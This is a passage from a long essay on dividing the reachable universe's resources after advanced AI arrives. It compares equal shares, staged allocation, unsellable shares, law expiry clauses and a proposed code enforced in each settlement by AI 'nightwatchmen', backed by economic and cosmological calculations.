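The epilogue also suggests setting aside 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The idea is attractive because someone who spent the 2030s making AI safer may have had less time to get rich. But somebody would have to decide who was altruistic, and that decision would allocate two billion galaxies. If people know the criteria in advance, they will do whatever the criteria measure, whether or not it helps anyone. One critic thinks the 10% set-aside is among the least likely parts of the scenario.

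Owners would have to respect a short list of universal rights, including freedom from slavery and torture. Defining slavery and torture precisely raises hard questions, such as what counts as an experience that feels bad. One author replied to a commenter that AI may be competent enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, in which case people should mostly leave them to it. The author also conceded that building AI that competent may be very hard, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The supplement suggests putting a nightwatchman on every probe to enforce property rights.

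The commenter who doubted that people would sell also objects, even with those rights in place, to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another participant replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out fight over whose values win. He argues that after centuries of religious war, live-and-let-live turned out better than most other settlements, and he expects dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years. But a third participant asks what would stop believers from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful. If many people did that, an early division would fix today's beliefs along with today's owners, one of the outcomes that people who favour a long reflection most want to avoid.

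The supplement's most direct concern is that people who expect a division according to bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion jockeying for position when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks. Equal claims are a sensible answer because nobody can enlarge an equal claim by getting stronger. But free resale weakens this answer a lot. If people can buy galaxies after the division, they have good reason to get as much money as possible before it, and to oppose any safety rule that delays their earnings. Critics already see this attitude in the jokes about "escaping the permanent underclass" that circulate among people who work on AI.

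The strongest parties may refuse to sign a division that ignores bargaining power. *AI 2040* tries to avoid this by having the United States and China raise the permitted level of AI together, so that neither gets far ahead. Without such a deal, equal shares would depend on the goodwill of whoever was ahead.

### Who gains under each first rule

The table shows roughly how many galaxies each of three people would receive, before any resale, under five possible rules for the first division. The estimates assume 20 billion galaxies, eight billion people and world assets of $500 trillion.

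| First rule | Indian with no assets | Tuvaluan with no assets | American with $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First possession | None | None | Whatever their machines reach first |
| Auction in which bidders spend 1% of world assets | None | None | Up to 4 billion |
| Equal share per person | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal share per UN member state, divided among its citizens | 0.07 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
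| Share in proportion to existing wealth | None | None | 40 million |

Under first possession, whoever has the best machines when settlement becomes possible would keep their power permanently. SpaceX has a large lead in space launch today. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) traces the company's dominance to a long American push to deregulate space, and reports that the company's stock-market listing in June 2026 made Elon Musk the first dollar trillionaire. But building factories that copy themselves would take far more than the ability to launch satellites, and a state or company with better AI might overtake SpaceX, or take control of it, before anyone reached another star.

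An auction would favour rich people who care most about distant galaxies. If bidders together spent 1% of the world's assets, the average galaxy would sell for $250, and a trillionaire who spent $1 trillion would get a fifth of the reachable universe. Sharing out the proceeds would give everyone else $625 each. A later government might well call such a sale unfair and cancel it, so an auction at such low prices is unlikely to settle who owns the galaxies. If bidders offered everything they had, the price would rise to $25,000 a galaxy, but people with no assets still couldn't buy one.

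Equal shares per person favour people alive on the day of the count, because everybody born later depends on gifts, purchases or inheritance. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, notes that Alaska's payments to residents from natural resources work well, but warns that a scheme like this must count everyone at a single instant, or people will have more children or migrate to collect more. Digital people would worsen the problem, since one of them could make a million copies just before the count. Governments could choose a date that had already passed, or treat all copies of one person as a single owner. They would still have to decide whether AI systems count. If some AI systems turn out to matter morally, a division among humans alone might exclude most of the minds that will ever exist.

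People can also easily see why equal shares are fair. A defender of the *AI 2040* scheme says he wants a rule that one can explain in a paragraph to a fairly smart person, who will then agree that it is reasonable. Many cleverer rules would fail this test.

Dividing space resources by state would make today's borders permanent, and perhaps today's governments too. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so equal shares per state would give each Tuvaluan around 145,000 times as much as each Indian. Making each state's share proportional to its population would remove this disparity, but a government might still keep the share for itself, and a ruler with 100 million galaxies would have little need for citizens' consent. Division by state does have a practical advantage, because states are the parties that sign treaties. However, the United States and China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty for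 equal shares, which would give them about 1% between them, so any real division by state would probably follow population, economic size or military strength.

Dividing shares in proportion to wealth would preserve the position of today's rich without making them bid for it. The rule is politically tempting because rich people might accept it more readily than any other. But it would also encourage everyone to acquire as much as they could before their wealth was measured, and it would leave nothing for people whose wealth is zero or negative, including about a quarter of Americans.

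These rules could still lead to similar outcomes. If most people sold their equal shares to the rich, the result might look much like a division by wealth. Whether they would sell depends partly on how well later trade works.

### Why wealth at the transition could decide later shares

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) give an economic reason to worry about who holds wealth when AI takes over most work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets) needed workers to use it. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and wages rise. In rich countries, capital has historically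 earned only 20–40% of national income.

If robots can do all the work, this correction disappears. Extra hammers stay useful because there can always be more robots to swing them, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. Shares in public companies are already much more concentrated than income. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of these shares, and the poorer half own 1%. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house adds very little to an economy of robot factories.

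Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The highest figure on record for a country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no wealth shocks. But they expect the rich to keep saving more and getting better returns, partly because small investors can't buy into fast-growing private companies. If the rich earned 50% a year and everyone else 40%, after 50 years a dollar invested by a rich person would be worth about 31 times as much as a dollar invested by anyone else. In Patel's summary of their essay, Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to control all the galaxies.

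In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) separates the essay's claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from its claim that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Someone could accept the first claim and still look for an alternative to the tax, such as an equal division of space.

Trammell and Patel want the tax rate to rise with a person's wealth. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, because people usually care less about their heirs' money than about their own, so a tax on inheritances should do less to discourage saving than a tax on their own money would. They also consider making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, so that the fortunes of the most determined savers can't outgrow everyone else's.

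Capital flight makes capital hard to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100%, this would take a year. Robot factories could also go where no country has jurisdiction, including outer space. A tax haven that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so the tax would work only if nearly everyone cooperated.

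Taxing natural resources avoids capital flight, but Trammell and Patel don't think it would be enough, because only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources. They add that this share will presumably rise to 100% as the world approaches technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which nearly all possible technologies have been developed. That supports dividing space early, though they don't use it to argue for this. Once machines can build almost anything, matter and energy are the main things still in short supply, so an equal claim to them is close to an equal claim to everything. Handing out the claims wouldn't discourage saving, and owners couldn't move the resources to a tax haven.

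Space claims might earn almost nothing for decades while other investments did extremely well. People with no other wealth would be most tempted to sell their claims when the price was furthest below what the claims would eventually be worth. Trammell and Patel see a similar danger on Earth, and suggest that governments might have to limit how fast poor people can spend the assets that they and their heirs will always need. A ban on selling space claims would have a similar effect.

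Another reason to divide space resources early is that ordinary people may later lose their political power. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because society will no longer need to reward hard work with high incomes. They suggest that people might keep some power even if their labour is no longer useful, since power can also come from being able to cause destruction. A commenter on their essay is unconvinced, arguing that engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state would want to protect itself against a population with such weapons. The commenter expects states to stop needing people as workers, soldiers and officials at about the same time. If that is right, most people may never again have as much bargaining power as they have now, so they should secure their shares soon.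 However, *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that anyone would honour the shares once people had lost that power.

### Does inequality matter if everyone owns a galaxy?

A critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue argues that unequal shares of space resources would matter mainly because they affect how long people can live. A bigger mansion soon stops making its owner happier, but a mind needs energy for every year it runs. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long. The critic objects that some people in the epilogue would therefore die a thousand times sooner than others because of who happened to be rich when AGI arrived. The critic adds that people in rich countries still die of poverty today, for example because they can't afford medical treatment, even though these countries are far richer than any society was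 500 years ago.

Defenders of the plan reply that even the smallest share would be vast. The Sun will give off roughly 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its ten-billion-year lifetime. A person who used ten kilowatts, about as much as an American uses now, could live on that for 4 × 10³² years if they could store it without loss. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Long before the energy ran out, the person would probably die in an accident or change so much that it's unclear whether they were still the same person, so extra galaxies would do little to lengthen their life.

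The critic's argument is stronger for people who want much larger minds or enormous families, because they could use up a galaxy. Someone who wants a mind powered by a billion stars loses about as much as the critic says. The dispute is therefore partly about what people will want when they can have nearly anything.

The defenders' reply also requires a minimum share that everyone keeps. If people can sell their whole claim, the smallest share is zero, and anyone who sold everything would depend on income from Earth. Giving each of eight billion people one star that nobody could sell or seize would take only about one in every 250 billion reachable stars. Even someone who wants to fill the universe with happy minds, and regards every other use as waste, would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this.

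A floor wouldn't remove the political danger, though. Rich people can already pay for lobbying and buy newspapers, and the owners of a million galaxies might use their wealth to change the law that protects everyone else's star. Some defenders of unequal shares accept this worry. They would happily take a long, healthy life and a large income while others owned the galaxies, but only if the political system was stable enough for them to keep what they had.

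## The case for allocating in stages and keeping the rules temporary

If governments hand out the whole reachable universe at once, one mistake affects all of it. The rule might turn out to be unfair, or most people might sell their galaxies for a month's income, and nothing would be left to compensate anyone. Under staged allocation, governments would assign some of the resources now and the rest later, so people could learn from the early rounds. Other proposals would ban people from selling their shares, or make space laws expire unless they are renewed.

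*Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the legal research institute LawAI, gives a historical reason to leave room for revision. Karl Marx expected capitalism to end in a crisis, and LawAI argues that he was wrong because he couldn't foresee how institutions would respond. Democracies built welfare states, and nobody in the nineteenth century could have guessed that coal mining jobs would give way to jobs like ultrasound technician. People who divide the galaxies in the 2040s will probably know even less about the year 3000 than Marx's contemporaries knew about our time. But LawAI also credits property rights and freedom of contract with industrial growth, and both work best when owners expect to keep what they have.

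### A tenth at a time

According to one critic, the space supplement to *AI 2040* suggests distributing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. Ten stages would use everything up if each distributed 10% of the original total, but some would always remain if each distributed 10% of what was left.

| Years from now | Still open, if each stage assigns a tenth of the original total | Still open, if each stage assigns a tenth of the remainder |
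| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 80% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 66% |
| 1 million | 40% | 53% |
| 100 million | 20% | 43% |
| 1 billion | 10% | 39% |
| 10 billion | 0% | 35% |

A tenth of the reachable universe is 2 billion galaxies. Dividing it equally among eight billion people would give each person a quarter of a galaxy, or about 60 billion stars, and leave the other nine-tenths unallocated.

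The dates are early compared with travel times. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If each stage assigned a tenth of the original total, 60% of it would have an owner before any probe from Earth could reach Andromeda. For a very long time, the stages would only assign titles to places nobody had visited, and these are much easier to correct than settlements.

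The expansion of space is a problem for the last stages. Ord estimates that about 20% of the volume now reachable from Earth will be out of reach in a billion years. If each stage allocated an equal tenth, 20% would still be unassigned just before the billion-year stage. If the earlier stages had given out the nearest galaxies first, almost none of that 20% would still be reachable. Sending probes to the far galaxies early, with instructions to hold those galaxies for their eventual recipients, would avoid this loss, but it would require trusting whoever controlled the probes for a billion years.

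### Shells of 1,000 light-years

The same critic prefers to allocate in stages by distance. Governments would assign everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a future competition or civic process.

The first shell is tiny. Near the Sun there are about four stars in every 1,000 cubic light-years, and fewer above and below the galaxy's disc, so a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years contains something like 15 million. That is about 0.006% of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars, or one star for every 530 people. It would take about 76 shells of the same thickness to reach the far edge of the galaxy, 2,500 to reach Andromeda, and 16.5 million to reach the edge of the reachable universe. If one shell opened every century, the last would open in 1.65 billion years. Many of the outer galaxies would have moved out of reach long before then, so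 later rounds would have to assign much thicker shells.

Allocating space in shells limits how much a compromise with the powerful gives away. The critic would accept a first round that reflected existing wealth if politics required it, because nearly everything would remain to be allocated. Under the 10% schedule, the same concession would give the rich 2 billion galaxies.

But the first shell contains the Sun, Mercury, the asteroids and every other star that a probe could reach in the next thousand years. The first round would therefore allocate everything anyone could use before the year 3000, even though it would leave 99.99% of the Milky Way's stars open. Whoever owned the solar system would also own the only place from which to launch probes to the other shells. It would be safer to give people titles to distant galaxies first and keep the solar system under shared control until late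 in the process.

### Who guards what nobody owns yet

Allocating in stages works only if nobody takes the unassigned resources in the meantime. For the first few decades, this could be enforced from within the solar system, because every launcher would be there and inspectors could watch them all. Once the first owners had industry around other stars, each of them could launch probes from there too, and news of a theft might take thousands of years to arrive.

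In the *AI 2040* supplement, as quoted by Forethought, an AI nightwatchman on each probe would prevent the new colony from sending out probes to seize resources "that belong to others". Staged allocation would need a wider rule, because the reserve doesn't yet belong to anyone. The nightwatchmen would need orders to treat unassigned stars as closed and to recognise a genuine decision to open them.

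That second order is difficult to write. Forethought suggests that the guards could change their policies after a vote, but warns against making their code too hard or too easy to update. The guards might ignore a legitimate decision to start the next round and keep the reserve closed forever if updating is too hard, and somebody could forge or buy the decision if it is too easy. Forethought also suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star. A staged schedule would keep them running at least until its last round, which could mean billions of years.

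Human governments have a poor record of keeping agreements going for even one century. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them, and that New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Astral Codex Ten therefore argues that the United States and China should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. A treaty that promises the second tenth in a hundred years would require much more patience. *AI 2040* avoids relying on human patience by putting AI systems in charge of things like nuclear weapons in about 2040, once people are very sure that the AI is aligned (that it reliably has the goals they intend), while humans keep making ordinary policy. Such systems could keep a reserve closed for a millennium,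 but people could then revise the schedule only as far as the systems allowed.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic's other idea is an inalienable share, which its owner could use but not sell, pledge or give up. The ban would also cover thousand-year leases and loans secured on the share, since a lender could take a star if the borrower stopped paying. The aim is to prevent a repeat of post-Soviet voucher privatisation, in which many ordinary Russians sold their shares of state companies cheaply.

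American law already has similar rules. A spendthrift clause in a trust stops the beneficiary from selling future payments and most creditors from seizing them before they are paid. Americans can't sign over their Social Security benefits or most pension rights, and they can't sell their organs. The critic adds that people can't sell themselves into slavery, even willingly, and sees a share that determines how long someone can live as part of that person's future.

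These rules have limits that would matter for stars. A pensioner can't sell the pension but can spend each payment as it arrives. The critic expects nearly everyone would find some use for their share, such as mining it and sending the output home. If owners may sell that output, a buyer could offer cash today for everything the star produces in the next thousand years, which would amount to a lease. A law could limit such contracts to ten years, but then the buyer might ask for a hundred consecutive contracts, all signed in advance. Courts would have to keep deciding which deals were disguised sales.

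The ban would also block trades that make both sides better off. If Ana would sell her galaxy for as little as $10,000 and Ben would pay up to $1 million for it, any price in between would benefit them both, and a ban would cost them $990,000 in combined gains. Owners also couldn't swap distant stars for nearby ones, pool their shares for a project that needs many stars, or give a galaxy to a good cause. A law could allow swaps of equal value, but it would need a way to tell when two galaxies were worth the same.

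Banning trade in only part of each share would avoid most of this loss. One star would support a person for an enormously long time, so a rule that let people trade everything except their last few stars would protect them from destitution and allow nearly every useful trade. It wouldn't satisfy the critic, who objects to unequal lifespans. Preventing those would require banning trade in nearly everything that affects lifespan, and the blocked trades would then be a serious loss.

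An inalienable share could still pass to heirs when its owner dies, which would let families accumulate shares through marriage and inheritance. If it instead returned to a common pool, it would be available for the next round of allocation.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take what it produces without using it up. He concluded that a person's portion goes back to society at death, and that the dead have no say in what happens to it.

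Jefferson drew the same conclusion about debts, laws and constitutions. French mortality tables suggested that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, the majority who had made a law would no longer exist, so he thought the law should expire. He called enforcing it any longer "an act of force" (quoted in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2025).

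James Madison disagreed. *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a Federalist Society video by the law professor Ilan Wurman, summarises his reply that the living owe a debt for the improvements made by the dead that they benefit from, including the Constitution. Madison also worried about property near the end of each term. Most property rights depend on laws, so if the laws lapsed, people who wanted the old arrangement back would fight people who wanted a new one, and meanwhile nobody would have much reason to invest. A Coursera course on Jefferson says that Madison found the scheme wildly impractical and that most commentators since have agreed.

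Madison's argument about improvements is much weaker for galaxies than for farms. Nobody has built anything in an unclaimed galaxy, so later generations owe nothing to the people who first took title to it. The builders of a working Dyson swarm, however, have a good claim to something in return. This suggests short terms for bare titles and longer ones for places where people have built things. Builders might still waste a great deal as their term runs out, by rushing to take as much as possible before it ends. Jefferson's usufruct deals with this problem for starlight, which keeps coming whether or not anyone collects it, but not for metal, which a tenant can mine and carry away.

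Jefferson's figure also depends on people dying at the usual rate. If medicine ended ageing, and one adult in 10,000 died each year from accidents, it would take about 6,900 years for half of them to die, and by his reasoning a law could last that long. A population of digital people who copied themselves might instead double in a week, so the people who made last month's laws would already be a small minority.

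### Expiry by calendar and by computation

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill proposes a version that doesn't depend on lifespans. Every major new law or institution would carry a reauthorization clause, which ends it after a set period unless the responsible body renews it. He gives 20 years as an example and thinks such clauses especially suit the use of space resources. A temporary rule can also be easier to agree on, since a government that dislikes it will soon get another chance to bargain.

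He also suggests measuring the period in "subjective" time, so that a law expires once computers have done a certain amount of computation. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems might do a century's worth of thinking in a year or two, so a 20-year law could be badly out of date before anyone had to review it.

Suppose a law expires after the world's computers have done 20 years' worth of work at the speed they had when it passed. If total computing speed doubles every six months, the law expires after about 2.4 years. If the legislature renews it for the same amount of computation, the second term lasts about six months and the third about three and a half months. Before long the legislature would do little except renew laws. It could prevent this by resetting the allowance to 20 years at the current speed each time. Every term would then last about 2.4 years, as long as the growth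 rate stayed the same.

Somebody would also have to measure the computation. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China track down 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a fairly accurate count might be possible. But a company that wanted a law to expire could run its machines on pointless tasks, and one that wanted to keep the law could run them less. Computation is also only a rough measure of how much anyone has thought about the law. Faster computers don't make human citizens think faster, so citizens would have 2.4 years to consider a 20-year law, while their AI advisers would have the equivalent of 20.

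Distance causes a problem for both kinds of clock. A colony 1,000 light-years away can see that a 20-year law has run out, but it won't hear about a renewal for a thousand years. Either the law lapses there every time, or the colony has to assume it continues until told otherwise. The home government could avoid this by setting terms of several thousand years for distant colonies, but the clause was meant to avoid binding people for that long. Expiry clauses therefore look much more useful for the solar system, and for the decades before the first launches, than for anything further out.

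The effect of an expiry date also depends on which rule expires. An expiring ban on claiming stars favours people who want to start claiming them, as a renewable pause does. But if a licence to use a star expires, its holder has to win a vote to keep it, so a law that made every licence temporary and kept the ban on unlicensed claims would favour caution. That ban would then be close to permanent, and whoever issued the licences would have a great deal of power.

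### How renewals go in practice

To support reauthorization clauses, Forethought cites one success, the interim agreements of the satellite network Intelsat. It gives no figures for how often legislatures renew laws without a real review. Such figures would be hard to produce because someone would have to judge which debates were serious. The history of temporary laws in Britain and America gives some idea of what to expect.

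Britain brought back its income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. It still expires every April, and Parliament has renewed it every time. Members argue about the rates, but hardly anyone proposes letting the tax lapse. After bombings in Birmingham in November 1974, Parliament passed emergency powers against terrorism in about two days. The powers were due to expire in six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them for 25 years, then replaced them with a permanent law.

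The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly renewed the other two until 2020. Congress also spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on programmes whose authorization has expired, so a law's expiry may change very little.

Expiry does sometimes work. The American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles ended in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. The ban had organised opponents, who only had to prevent a vote. A temporary law seems most likely to end when some powerful group wants it to. This is worrying for space, because the owners of the first galaxies would be the best-organised group in any debate about renewing their titles. The people who might benefit from a new division would be numerous and scattered, and some would not have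 been born yet.

Starting in 1976, about three dozen American states tried to force real reviews by passing laws that closed government agencies unless the legislature voted to keep them. Many legislators found that the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies, and about a third of the states later repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its version, which has a permanent staff to examine each agency and recommend changes. Most agencies there survive, often with new rules. This suggests that a review of space titles would need a set date, its own investigators, and a plan for what happens if renewal fails. It would also need to prevent holders from using each term to secure a longer one, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity.

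### Early owners and the later rounds

The people who do best in the first round have a reason to cancel the later ones. Suppose the richest 1% receive all of the first tenth of space resources, and governments have promised to divide the other 90% equally among everyone. If the promise holds, the rich end up with 10.9% of the total. If they cancel the later rounds and take the remaining 90%, they get everything, or about nine times as much. Everyone else has no space resources yet and may be unable to stop them.

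If governments divide the first tenth equally, the same 1% start with 0.1% of the total and the other 99% hold 9.9%. The reserve is just as tempting, but if the 1% try to take it, they face owners with 99 times as much. This is a strong reason to make the first round the fairest, and it counts against the critic's willingness to let existing wealth decide that round.

Early owners might also outgrow everyone else. If an owner's wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than other people's, the ratio between them would increase 2.7-fold after a century, when the second stage was due, and about 21,000-fold after a millennium. Such growth would probably stop long before then, once the owner was using all the energy in their holdings. But the long gaps between stages would give a small advantage plenty of time to build up. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*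 thinks that even a one-year delay in starting exponential growth could be decisive between rival powers. If so, the first round of allocation might already settle the rest.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* would spread power across more companies and countries, which would make it harder for any one owner to take over the later rounds. The critic adds that several rounds let people fix problems as they find them, which a single handout doesn't allow. That is true only while the people who gain from a problem can't block the fix. One commenter on the critic's proposal expects people to become more open to redistribution. People now defend inequality as a reward for hard work and talent, and many oppose redistribution because they hope to be rich one day. Neither reason would apply if AI did all the work, so voters in later rounds might insist on equal shares more firmly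 than voters today would.

### Voters who copy themselves

Copying people would distort a vote on a later round as easily as it would distort an equal division by headcount. One reader of the critic's proposal added that people could have very many children and, possibly in secret, shape them to agree with their parents. The critic replied that all clones of a person could count as one, and that forcing values on children might violate their rights.

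Suppose a settlement of 100 people will vote on who gets the next shell. The week before the vote, one of them, a digital person named Ada, makes 900 copies of herself.

| | One vote per person | One vote per lineage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada's influence before copying | 1% | 1% |
| Combined influence of Ada and her copies | 90.1% | 1% |
| Influence of each copy | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Influence of each person who made no copies | 0.1% | 1% |

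With one vote per person, Ada wins every vote, and the other 99 people have to copy themselves as fast as she does or give up. They would all end up spending their resources on extra voters. Giving each original person and their descendants one vote to share removes the reason to make copies for votes.

Splitting one vote among all of a person's copies works well in the week after the copying, when all 901 Adas want the same thing. A thousand years later they may have different friends, beliefs and enemies, and some may have forgotten that they were ever Ada. Each would still have 1/901 of the influence of a neighbour who was never copied. If 800 of them were being badly treated, they would have less than one vote between them to oppose it.

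The law would also have to define a copy. If a copy with a few altered memories starts a new lineage, Ada can slightly edit each of her copies and get all her votes back. If ordinary children belong to their parents' lineages, large families lose influence with every generation. A couple with four children, for example, would leave each child half a vote. The law could instead give new people a full vote after they have lived independently for a century, but Ada might be willing to wait, since the second and third stages of the 10% schedule are 900 years apart.

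Giving each lineage one vote also fixes the electorate on the day the count begins. Only descendants of the people on the list could vote in later rounds. AI systems that weren't descended from any of them would have no say in who received the galaxies, even though the galaxies would stay unallocated for centuries.

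## The case for one permanent code enforced in every settlement

Expiry dates and later rounds would keep most rules for space open to change, but a law that lapses after 20 years would do little to stop a settlement that could destroy all the others, or torture billions of minds where nobody can reach them. Forethought therefore wants a short code that binds every settlement from its founding, enforced by an AI nightwatchman in each one. It admits that sending out these guards would itself be a lock-in event, but argues that this may be close to the least lock-in that avoids catastrophe. The alternatives it mentions would lock in more. One fills space with identical happy computation, and another lets a single wise AI make every important decision in each star system.

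The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people against attack. Some libertarians hope that space will let people escape even this minimal state. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who saw in space "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Forethought likes the variety this would bring and objects only to letting settlers leave without any guard.

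### Why punishment comes too late

Police on Earth mostly act after a crime, which works because news travels fast and somebody has the job of responding. But a radio message to the nearest star takes over four years. By comparison, Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the sailing time from England to Australia.

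If a group in Andromeda conquered its neighbours, people in the Milky Way would find out 2.5 million years later, and a fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light would need slightly more than another 2.5 million years to get there. The conquerors would have had five million years to prepare. It also isn't clear who would send the fleet, since people in every other galaxy would rather strengthen their own defences and leave the attack to someone else. And if star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, the fleet would probably lose.

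The physicist Olson (2022) calculates that if a civilisation expands faster than about 26% of the speed of light, settlements in most of the volume it eventually occupies will never be able to signal their home galaxy. Home could therefore not respond to anything that happened in them.

A simple model gives the same figure. Let R be the 16.5 billion light-years that light leaving Earth today could cover. Settlers who travel at a constant fraction v of the speed of light will eventually fill a sphere of radius vR. A settlement can signal home only if it is within vR / (1 + v), because the journey out and the message back must both finish before expansion cuts the two places off from each other. The share of the settled volume that can signal home is therefore 1 / (1 + v)³, which is one half when v is 0.26. If the settlement must also receive a reply, the share is 1 / (1 + 2v)³.

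| Speed of expansion | Share of settled volume that can ever signal home | Share that can also receive a reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26% of light speed | 50% | 28% |
| 50% of light speed | 30% | 13% |
| 80% of light speed | 17% | 6% |
| 99% of light speed | 13% | 4% |

These figures assume that each settlement sends its message on the day its settlers arrive. A crime committed a billion years later would be even harder to report.

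### What the code would forbid

Forethought wants the guards to prevent three harms: a wasteful race for territory, acts that could destroy other settlements, and enormous suffering. A cruel or misguided ruler with a star's worth of computers could cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than factory farming does today. Strong defences would protect peaceful settlements from conquest, but they would also protect this ruler from anyone who wanted to intervene.

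Guards could also make agreements possible that distance would otherwise prevent. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth wants someone to run copies of him in Andromeda, and Andy in Andromeda wants more hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Each agrees to do what the other wants, but Earl can't tell what Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for at least two million years, and he will have kept his own side of the bargain the whole time. If both could ask their local nightwatchmen to check and enforce the contract, neither would have to trust the other.

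### How the nightwatchman would work

Under Forethought's proposal, people who wanted to settle Tau Ceti, a star about 12 light-years away, would not be allowed to send a probe out of the solar system without a superintelligent nightwatchman on board. Sending the nightwatchman later would be risky, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower it. A very slow probe, or one that can't copy itself, would pose no threat and could go without one, but nobody yet knows exactly which probes are safe enough to exempt.

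At Tau Ceti, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else in the system. To do this it monitors industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligences, which must either share its aims or be too weak to interfere with it. It can also inspect what people use their computers for. It stops them from building weapons that could destroy other settlements, from causing suffering on a vast scale and from disabling the nightwatchman. Settlers are otherwise free to set up a monarchy, a commune or a monastery.

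When the colony wants to send a probe to another star, the nightwatchman checks that a copy of itself is on board and that the launch breaks no rule against racing. The code therefore spreads as fast as the settlers do. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that the nightwatchmen could collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

Legitimate authorities could update the code after a vote, or when scientists discovered a new way of destroying the universe. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a galaxy-wide vote would take around 100,000 years even if officials counted the ballots at its centre. If settlers expand at 99% of the speed of light, the outermost galaxies will never receive an update that leaves Earth more than about 165 million years from now. Forethought expects that settlements will need few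 warnings about new dangers, because people will probably have done most of the relevant science before they leave. Moral mistakes could take longer to notice, and for the most distant settlements the code would be nearly final at launch.

Forethought thinks the best time for the guards to switch themselves off would be once the expansion of space has separated the galaxies so far that a disaster in one can't reach another. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay discussed below, says the Local Group, the small cluster containing the Milky Way and Andromeda, will be isolated from the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. Forethought responds to worries about such long surveillance by saying that, on plausible theories of cosmology, the vast majority of lives might come after the separation. But switching off the guards would also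 remove the protection against suffering, so someone who wanted to torture others could wait until then.

### One disaster among billions of settlements

Forethought calls it a "statistical inevitability" that some settlement will go wrong, even if each one is very unlikely to. Suppose there are N settlements and each independently has a chance p of causing a disaster at some point in its history. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p, this depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of disasters. The chance of at least one is over 99% if Np is 5 and about 1% if Np is 0.01.

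| Chance of disaster in each settlement | 1,000 settlements | 1 billion settlements | 250 billion settlements, one for each star in the Milky Way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | Under 0.000001% | 0.1% | 22% |
| 1 in a quadrillion | Under 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.025% |

Nobody can estimate p to within a factor of a thousand. For the Milky Way, changing p by that much can turn a 22% risk into near-certainty or almost nothing. But "inevitable" becomes more plausible as people settle more galaxies. With a settlement at each of 2 × 10²¹ stars, p would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ to keep the total risk below 1%.

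The same calculation applies to the guards. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. If there were a guard at each of those stars, each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be far below 1 in 2 × 10²¹.

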